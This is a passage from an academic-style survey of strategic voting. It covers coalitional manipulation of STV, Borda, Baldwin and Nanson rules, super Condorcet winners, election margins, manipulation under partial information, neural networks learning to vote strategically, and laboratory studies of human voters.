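The exception is large elections under impartial culture, where a negative result is nearly always conclusive too. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* proves this by constructing the manipulation. Suppose the winner c is below the average in some set of candidates. One group of manipulators changes its ballots so that everyone outside the set drops out first. A second group then evens out the votes among c's rivals in the set, so that they all finish above c. Every manipulator ranks c last, so they prefer any other winner. The construction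 works because random totals stay close to their averages, so a small part of the electorate can rearrange them.

The probability that a super Condorcet winner exists then follows from a calculation with normal distributions. For each set of opponents, one takes the number of first places by which c exceeds the average. In a large electorate these excesses are jointly normal, and c is a super Condorcet winner when all of them are positive. With three candidates there are three excesses, with correlations of 1/3, 1/√2 and 1/√2. The standard formula for three normal variables, multiplied by three because any candidate could be the one, gives

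3/4 + (3/4π)·arcsin(1/3) ≈ 83.1%

There is no such simple formula for larger numbers of candidates, and the paper evaluates the integrals numerically, with errors of about 0.1 percentage points.

| Candidates | Sets to check | Elimination orders | Large elections with a super Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 83.1% |
| 4 | 7 | 24 | 65.3% |
| 5 | 15 | 120 | 50.1% |
| 6 | 31 | 720 | 37.8% |
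| 8 | 127 | 40,320 | 21.5% |
| 10 | 511 | 3,628,800 | 12.1% |
| 12 | 2,047 | 479,001,600 | 6.7% |
| 14 | 8,191 | 8.7 × 10^10 | 3.8% |

Simulations with 100,000 elections per point agreed closely with these limits.

Impartial culture makes such winners unusually rare because it gives no candidate an advantage. Durand's 2025 paper also studies a model called perturbed culture, in which each voter adopts one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. In any set of r candidates, the favourite's expected share is θ + (1 − θ)/r, which is above the average of 1/r for every positive θ. The chance that a coalition can manipulate STV therefore falls to zero exponentially fast as the electorate grows. Even if θ is only 5%, with 10,000 voters the favourite's expected total in a two-candidate contest is 250 votes above the average, or about five standard deviations.

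### Evidence from real ballots

Durand tested the idea on two collections of real preferences, one built from Netflix ratings and the other from political elections collected by FairVote, an American organisation that campaigns for ranked ballots.

| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Original profiles | 2,243 | 162 |
| Profiles after random perturbation | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| With a super Condorcet winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |
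| Where no coalition can manipulate STV | 95.87% | 96.30% |

The simple test therefore identifies 98% of the safe profiles in the Netflix data and over 99% in the FairVote data. The samples are less varied than their size suggests, since each FairVote election appears in 62 perturbed versions. Many FairVote ballots also rank only some of the candidates, and Durand completed them at random.

Simulations like these combine exact and approximate methods. Durand's 2026 paper uses SVVAMP, which classifies each profile as manipulable, not manipulable, or undecided. A successful set of coalition ballots proves that a profile is manipulable, and a condition such as having a super Condorcet winner can prove that it is not. If the program finds neither proof, the profile stays undecided, and the results show it as a margin of error. Durand found few undecided profiles for most rules. Under STV, fewer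 than 12% of the Netflix profiles were manipulable at every number of candidates from 3 to 11.

Work on election margins, such as *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* by Blom, Ek and colleagues (2025), offers different evidence because the altered ballots that make up a margin can belong to anyone, and the changes can come from error or fraud as well as strategy.

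Thomas Magrino and co-authors published a branch-and-bound search for exact instant-runoff margins in 2011, and Michelle Blom, Peter Stuckey, Vanessa Teague and others later developed it further. Among the elimination orders that would produce a different winner, the search looks for one that requires the fewest changed ballots. It builds the orders backwards, starting with the last candidates standing. For each partial order, it calculates a minimum number of changes. If that minimum is no lower than the number of changes in a solution already found, it discards every order with the same ending.

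In the 21-voter election, w leads p 13 to 8 in the final round, so p needs at least three changed ballots to beat w in that round. But changing one of w's five first places to a first place for p leaves w tied for last with a and b, and w drops out. Once the search has found this one-ballot change, it can discard every order that ends with w and p. With 20 candidates, one such step would discard 18!, or 6.4 × 10^15, orders.

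This is how the faster of the algorithms mentioned earlier could solve the Minneapolis election so quickly, despite its 36! possible elimination orders. Typical real elections also seem easy for this search, but its success does not directly measure how hard manipulation is.

The two problems also differ in the 21-voter example, where the margin is one but the smallest coalition that can manipulate the election has two members. The single ballot that changes the result belongs to a supporter of w, who has no reason to change it. The margin is therefore a lower limit on coalition size. If it is 1,000, a coalition needs at least 1,000 members and may need more.

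Someone altering ballots may also want to avoid triggering an automatic recount. *Election Manipulation 100* looks for the fewest changes that would give a new winner a lead of at least 100 votes in the last round of an Australian lower-house contest, which is enough to avoid one. Changing the winner and then altering up to 100 more ballots always works, but in a few seats fewer changes are enough.

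### Two manipulators under Borda

A single voter can manipulate a Borda election with the greedy procedure described in the first section, but manipulation by two voters is NP-hard. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014) prove this in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson’s and Baldwin’s*, and Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger independently found another proof.

Under Borda, every manipulator should rank their preferred candidate, p, first, which fixes p's final score. Each rival can then receive only a limited number of points without overtaking p, and the coalition has to distribute the remaining points on its ballots within those limits.

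In the hard elections, one rival has no room and must come last on both ballots, while another has enough room to come second on both. The remaining q rivals must receive each of the scores 1 to q exactly twice, once from each ballot, and their combined room equals the total of these scores. For example, if three rivals have room for 3, 4 and 5 points, one ballot can give them 1, 3 and 2 and the other 2, 1 and 3. Deciding whether such a pair of ballots exists is NP-complete in general. As in a hung veto election, the difficulty depends on there being no slack.

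Davies and colleagues compared three fast heuristics that try to elect p with as few manipulators as possible. The heuristics differ in an example where two voters outside the coalition rank the candidates c, a, b, p and b, c, a, p. The Borda scores from these votes are 5 for c, 4 for b, 3 for a and 0 for p.

The oldest method, Reverse, fills in one ballot at a time. It puts p first and ranks the others in reverse order of their current scores:

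| After ballot | Ranking added | a | b | c | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p, a, b, c | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | p, a, b, c | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | p, c, b, a | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

It needs three manipulators here, although two are enough. Reverse never uses more than one manipulator too many under Borda.

The two newer methods, Largest Fit and Average Fit, fill in all the ballots together. With two manipulators, p gets 6 points, and the coalition still has to hand out the scores 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Largest Fit gives the largest remaining score to the rival with the lowest total who still needs a score. All the candidates end on 6 points, so p wins if the tie-breaking rule favours p. The ballots are p, b, a, c and p, a, c, b.

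The method can safely hand out scores without tracking which ballot each one comes from. Davies and colleagues proved that if every score appears exactly k times and every candidate receives k scores, one can always rearrange the scores into k proper rankings without changing anyone's total. The proof takes one score from each candidate to form a complete ballot, then repeats this with the remaining scores.

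Average Fit improves on Largest Fit by also using the number of scores each rival still has to receive. It chooses the rival with the most room per remaining score and gives that rival the largest score that fits. In the example, it finds the same two ballots.

The researchers tested the heuristics on elections with up to 128 candidates, using a constraint solver to find the true minimum number of manipulators.

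| Vote model | Elections | Reverse optimal | Largest Fit optimal | Average Fit optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 32,502 | 74.9% | 83.0% | 98.7% |
| Urn model | 31,529 | 76.3% | 41.7% | 99.7% |

Average Fit never did worse than Reverse in these elections. Largest Fit did badly on correlated votes, sometimes needing 14 more manipulators than the minimum.

The table leaves out the elections that the exact solver could not finish within an hour, 177 under impartial culture and one under the urn model. These might be the hardest ones. Even if Average Fit had failed on all of them, its success rate under impartial culture would still be about 98.2%. The exact solver solved more than 99% of the problems to optimality, which is stronger evidence that they are easy.

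Similar evidence predates the proof that the unweighted problem is NP-hard. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) reported that heuristics found an optimal manipulation in 99% of more than 60,000 random elections.

A simple count can also show that a coalition is too small. On each ballot, any j rivals together receive at least 0 + 1 + ... + (j − 1) = j(j − 1)/2 points. So k manipulators cannot succeed unless, for every j, the j rivals with the least room have room for at least k·j(j − 1)/2 points in total. In the example with two manipulators, the three rivals have room for 1, 2 and 3 points. The running totals of 1, 3 and 6 meet the required totals of 0, 2 and 6, the last one exactly, so the count does not rule out this coalition.

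*The Geometry of Coalition Power* (2026) uses inequalities of this kind to describe the point totals a coalition can give the candidates under any scoring rule that awards points by place. The inequalities define a continuous region, which includes totals that could only be produced by casting fractions of ballots. A coalition can therefore pass the test even when no set of whole ballots achieves the result it wants.

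### Baldwin's and Nanson's rules

In each round, Baldwin's rule removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score, and Nanson's removes every candidate below the average score. The Borda heuristics work less well on these two rules, which are NP-hard to manipulate even for a single manipulator.

Davies and colleagues generated 3,000 elections with five candidates and five outside voters, and discarded the roughly 20% in which p already won. They found the minimum number of manipulators by brute force. They also tried two heuristics designed for elimination rules, Eliminate and RevEliminate. Both rank p first. Eliminate puts the candidates who drop out earliest at the bottom of the ballot, and RevEliminate puts them just below p.

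| Rule and vote model | Average Fit optimal | Eliminate optimal | RevEliminate optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, impartial culture | 99.8% | 95.7% | 10.7% |
| Baldwin, impartial culture | 75.8% | 62.2% | 75.2% |
| Nanson, impartial culture | 78.0% | 65.4% | 66.9% |
| Baldwin, urn model | 77.3% | 68.9% | 83.4% |
| Nanson, urn model | 79.8% | 72.2% | 79.4% |

Reverse's guarantee also does not hold under these rules. Davies and colleagues constructed Baldwin elections with 7 candidates and 42n voters in which Reverse uses at least 10n more manipulators than necessary. For Nanson's rule, they found a similar family of elections with only 4 candidates.

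They concluded that elimination rules are harder to manipulate in practice. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that these particular heuristics often fail to find the minimum number of manipulators. Brute force could solve the elections, and a heuristic that uses one manipulator too many still elects p. No comparable experiment measures how much search an exact algorithm needs under Baldwin's or Nanson's rule as the number of candidates grows.

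Baldwin and Nanson leave coalitions fewer opportunities to manipulate than Borda does, however hard those opportunities are to find. Durand calculated how strongly voters must favour one ranking, in the perturbed culture model, before coalitional manipulation becomes impossible in almost every large election. With five candidates, the critical value of θ is 50% for Borda, 20% for both Baldwin and Nanson, and zero for STV. The rules came in the same order on the Netflix profiles.

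## What the measurements assume about information and voters

Every manipulation search described so far starts with a complete list of the other voters' ballots. The STV experiments also use random or resampled votes, settle ties in the manipulator's favour and run the search on a computer. Their low node counts show that a program with full information can usually find a manipulation quickly, or prove that none exists. They don't measure how hard the same task is for a voter who has only a poll.

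### One uncertain ballot

If finding a manipulation is NP-hard with full knowledge of the votes, it is also NP-hard under uncertainty, because full knowledge is a special case of uncertainty. A problem that is easy with full knowledge is not necessarily easy under uncertainty, since a fast method for one known profile may not help when many profiles are possible.

The STV search requires knowing the totals in every round. If two profiles are possible, the manipulator can run the search on each, but the two runs may return different ballots, and the manipulator can cast only one.

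In the running example, the eleventh voter's true ranking is p, a, b, and the ballot b, p, a elects p. Suppose the voter learned the other ten ballots from a poll, but one of p's four supporters may since have decided to rank b first.

| Eleventh ballot | If the poll is right | If one of p's supporters has moved to b |
|---|---|---|
| p, a, b (sincere) | a wins | p wins |
| b, p, a | p wins | a or b wins |

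In the last column, if the voter votes sincerely, candidate a comes last with three first-place votes and drops out, and p then beats b by seven to four. If the voter casts the insincere ballot, a and p tie for last with three first-place votes each, and p drops out. Candidate a then wins only if all three of p's remaining supporters rank a above b.

If the voter values p at 1, a at 1/2 and b at 0, and expects b to win in the worst case, the insincere ballot is better only if the probability that the poll is right is above 2/3. The voter has almost nothing to compute, since only six ballots are possible, and the difficulty comes from not knowing one other voter's ballot.

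With few candidates, a computer can handle this kind of uncertainty by sampling. For six candidates, it can draw 10,000 profiles that fit the poll and count each profile once with each of the 720 possible ballots, which takes 7.2 million counts. With 20 candidates there are far too many ballots for this, and none of Walsh's measurements covers that case.

### Complexity results for uncertain votes

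Conitzer and Sandholm studied a voter who knows only the probabilities of the other ballots and asks whether candidate p can win with probability greater than r. They proved that this problem is NP-hard for a single weighted voter whenever the corresponding problem is NP-hard for a weighted coalition with full knowledge. Under STV and Borda, the single voter's problem is already NP-hard with three candidates.

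The proof replaces each coalition member with an independent voter of the same weight who is equally likely to cast any ballot, and sets r to zero. Candidate p then has a nonzero chance of winning if and only if the coalition could have elected p. The single manipulator's ballot has weight 0, so the only hard part is working out p's chance of winning.

For unweighted votes, the proof needs groups of voters who are certain to vote identically, because k identical ballots act like one ballot of weight k. If unweighted voters vote independently and the number of candidates is fixed, a program can add the voters one at a time and track the probability of each possible tally. The number of tallies is polynomial in the number of voters, so the problem is in P.

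Setting r to zero also limits the result's practical meaning, because hardly any voter needs to distinguish a zero chance from a minute one. A program that counts 10,000 random profiles can estimate p's chance with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, even if the exact question is NP-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm suggested that their results might reduce concern about manipulation when voters know little about each other, but they also called NP-hardness "only a weak guarantee".

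In *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (2011), Conitzer, Walsh and Xia considered a cautious voter who knows only part of the other voters' rankings. This voter misreports only if some insincere ballot never gives a worse result than the sincere ballot and sometimes gives a better one. In the poll example, the ballot b, p, a fails this test. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether such a ballot exists. Maximin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best.

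| Rule | All ballots known | A few pairs unknown on each ballot | Nothing known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | P | P | no such ballot, if n ≥ 6(m − 2) |
| Borda | P | NP-hard | no such ballot |
| Copeland, maximin | P | NP-hard | no such ballot |
| STV | NP-hard | NP-hard | not covered by the theorems |

For Borda and maximin, four unknown pairs per ballot are enough to make the problem hard. In the Borda proof, the voter considers moving a candidate c down one place. This can change the result only if c would otherwise win, so the voter must determine whether some way of filling in the unknown pairs makes c win. As in the earlier hardness proofs, the election is specially constructed. Its ballots make this question equivalent to an exact cover problem, and c can win only if several scores are exactly equal.

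The protection in the last column is stronger because a cautious voter who knows nothing about the other votes has no manipulation to find under these rules, however much computing power is available. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia add that most rules are immune if the voter knows only who is currently winning.

Less cautious voters face different computational problems. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* distinguishes weak manipulation, where a ballot elects p under at least one way of completing the other votes, from strong manipulation, where it elects p under all of them. In the poll example, the ballot b, p, a is a weak manipulation but not a strong one. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) shows that manipulating several rules is easy with complete information but intractable when the manipulators know only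 partial votes. The effect of the missing information depends on which kind of manipulation they attempt.

### When other voters also respond to polls

The standard problem keeps the other ballots fixed, but other voters may be strategic too. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) models plurality voters who treat a poll as only approximately right and give less weight to results further from it. Their votes settle into an equilibrium if they switch only when switching would help under at least one plausible result and hurt under none.

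Bolder voters may never settle on a ballot. Surugue and Destercke constructed an election with ten voters and four candidates in which voters give equal weight to every result within one vote of the poll, and two of them keep switching their ballots back and forth. A manipulator who relies on the latest poll may therefore be responding to ballots that are about to change. Their results cover only plurality and do not address how hard the calculations are.

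A voter could also recruit like-minded people instead of lying. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many extra copies of a voter's sincere ballot it takes, in the worst case, to match the best manipulation. With n voters, including the manipulator, and m candidates, it takes n − 1 copies under STV and m − 2 under Borda. For 101 voters and five candidates, that is 100 extra ballots under STV and three under Borda. An STV manipulation can therefore be very valuable to a voter with reliable information, even though the chance to use one is rare.

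### Neural networks with limited information

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (2024), Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit tested how well a manipulator can do with the kind of information a poll might provide. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote in elections with 3 to 6 candidates and 5, 6, 10, 11, 20 or 21 voters. The networks came in 26 sizes, with up to three hidden layers.

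Each network took as input one voter's utilities for the candidates and one of six kinds of information about the electorate, such as each candidate's number of first-place votes, the winner of every head-to-head contest, or only the candidates who would win if everyone voted sincerely. It output one of the m! possible ballots. Holliday and colleagues measured the average gain over sincere voting, as a fraction of the difference between the voter's utilities for the best and worst candidates. For comparison, they calculated the gain of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot.

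The eight rules were plurality, Borda, STV, maximin (called Minimax), Nanson and three others that elect any candidate who beats every rival head to head: Black's rule, Split Cycle and Stable Voting. Borda was highly manipulable even when the network was given only the winner of each head-to-head contest, and learning to manipulate it took smaller networks than learning to manipulate Stable Voting. STV was quite resistant, although the ideal manipulator gained more under it than under some of the other rules. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable under all three vote models.

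The STV result depends on what information the network receives. With six candidates, first-place totals were not enough to manipulate STV profitably, but networks given only the sincere winners achieved 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, networks given only the sincere winners gained almost nothing or lost.

None of this resistance comes from NP-hardness, because a fully informed program could try all 720 ballots for six candidates. Nanson's rule is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates is unlimited, yet networks learned to profit from manipulating it under two of the vote models. The networks' shortfall must come from missing information or imperfect learning, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two. Separating them would require comparing each network with the best possible choice given the same information, which Holliday and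 colleagues did not calculate. Their method is also infeasible beyond six candidates, so it cannot test the large elections where search might matter.

### Human voters

Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, paid people to vote in laboratory elections. Five candidates, A to E, stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each participant also had a position on the line and could earn 20 euros, minus one euro for each unit of distance between that position and the winner's. Groups voted four times under the same rule and saw the results after each election.

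Under plurality, a model of strategic voting correctly predicted 54% of testable votes in the first election and 87% in the fourth. Four sessions of 21 people each included STV elections, 16 in all. In these, voters ranked about 91% of all candidate pairs on their ballots in the sincere order. The researchers concluded that people vote sincerely when strategic calculations are too demanding.

That conclusion is an inference, because Van der Straeten and colleagues did not calculate the best strategic ballot under STV. The 91% is a share of pairs, not ballots, and means that voters reversed about 0.9 pairs per ballot on average. The sincere share fell from 96% in the first election to 88% in the third and fourth, so some participants may have been learning to vote strategically.

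Many participants may also have voted sincerely partly because they had little to gain from doing otherwise. Candidate C would have beaten every rival head to head but never won under STV. Once A and E have dropped out of a sincere count, B and D have at least eight votes each and C has at most five. Even if one supporter of B or D moves to C, C is still last at that stage.

The two-round elections are better evidence that people find some strategies difficult. In these elections, the top two candidates go to a runoff if nobody wins a majority. A participant at position 7 earned 19 euros if B, their favourite, won, 17 if C won and 13 if D won. C was expected to win any runoff, so a runoff that included C was worth 17 euros, while one between B and D was worth 16 on average. The participant should therefore have voted for C. Among moderate voters whose strategic and sincere votes differed,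 only 17 of 91 made the strategic choice. But most participants near the ends of the line did abandon a favourite with no chance.

A computer compares 17 and 16 euros in no measurable time. People find it hard to see which comparison to make and to accept an answer that seems wrong, and a count of search nodes measures neither. A voting app could remove much of this difficulty if it had reliable information about the other ballots.

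Making manipulation difficult doesn't guarantee that ballots show what voters really want. In a later laboratory experiment on instant-runoff voting, Dellis and Kröger (2024) confirmed that complexity impedes strategic voting, but found that voters tended to adopt a rule of thumb instead of voting sincerely.

### Vote models and ties

Impartial culture, which makes all rankings equally likely, has no clear favourites, so in a large electorate it overstates how often a manipulator can succeed and how often the STV search splits. The networks' gains are consistent with the point about success. They were largest under impartial culture, smaller when rankings clustered around a common one, and smallest when voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates.

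Favourable tie-breaking also overstates success. Suppose nine other voters choose between two finalists at random. The manipulator's candidate trails by five to four with probability 24.6%, and the manipulator's vote then creates a tie. Under the usual convention the candidate always wins that tie, while drawing lots would halve the manipulator's chance of success to 12.3%. With ten other voters, no tie is possible after the manipulator votes, so the convention makes no difference. Small experiments can therefore give different results for odd and even electorates. Holliday and colleagues found that the treatment of ties under STV mattered significantly with three candidates and an even number of voters.

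### Single-peaked preferences

The worst-case results assume that voters can submit any ranking. In *The Shield that Never Was*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) studied elections in which all ballots, including the coalition's, are single-peaked along a line that everyone knows.

When ballots are single-peaked, the problem for weighted coalitions under veto becomes easy. A single-peaked ballot always ranks one of the two end candidates last, so with three or more candidates, any candidate between them receives no vetoes. Candidate p can therefore win only if nobody vetoes p, and the coalition only has to check whether any outside voter has done so. The hung elections described earlier cannot arise, because they need vetoes against all three candidates.

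Finding a manipulation also becomes easy for Borda with three candidates. If p is in the middle, at most one rival can be ahead of p, so every coalition member ranks p first and that rival last. If p is at one end, a single-peaked ballot with p first has only one order. In both cases, the coalition no longer has to divide its weight between two rivals.

Other hardness results still hold. Manipulating Borda with a weighted coalition is NP-complete for four candidates, and Walsh proved in 2007 that manipulating weighted STV is NP-hard for three. When each voter vetoes three candidates, the problem is in P for three or four candidates, NP-complete for five, and in P again for six or more.

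Faliszewski and colleagues call single-peakedness a widely studied but extreme model, since a few voters may care about a different issue. Their results show that a hardness proof can depend on combinations of ballots that some electorates would never produce. Because real electorates may not fit the model, the results don't show that veto or Borda is easy to manipulate in every real election.

### Computation and the other barriers

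Computation may still be a barrier to manipulation. If a cautious voter doesn't know how each of the other ballots ranks a few pairs of candidates, finding a manipulation becomes NP-hard under several rules where it is otherwise easy, though this is a worst-case result. People also miss strategies that a computer would find at once, but software can help them. In committee-sized elections a computer can try every ballot, so the main obstacle is knowing how the others will vote. If the ballots are public and one person votes last, that person already knows the other votes, and the complete-information experiments describe the situation well.

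In a large electorate, a single voter can seldom change the result by voting strategically, and a coalition has to organise itself. A political party can both work out the strategy and organise the voters. Van der Straeten and colleagues point out that in some countries that use STV, parties recommend a complete ranking, so their supporters do not have to work out a strategy themselves. But supporters may refuse to follow the recommendation, so a party may know exactly which ballots it needs and still be unable to get enough people to cast them. Berker and colleagues cite Australian parties whose voters punished them for issuing tactical recommendations in instant-runoff elections.
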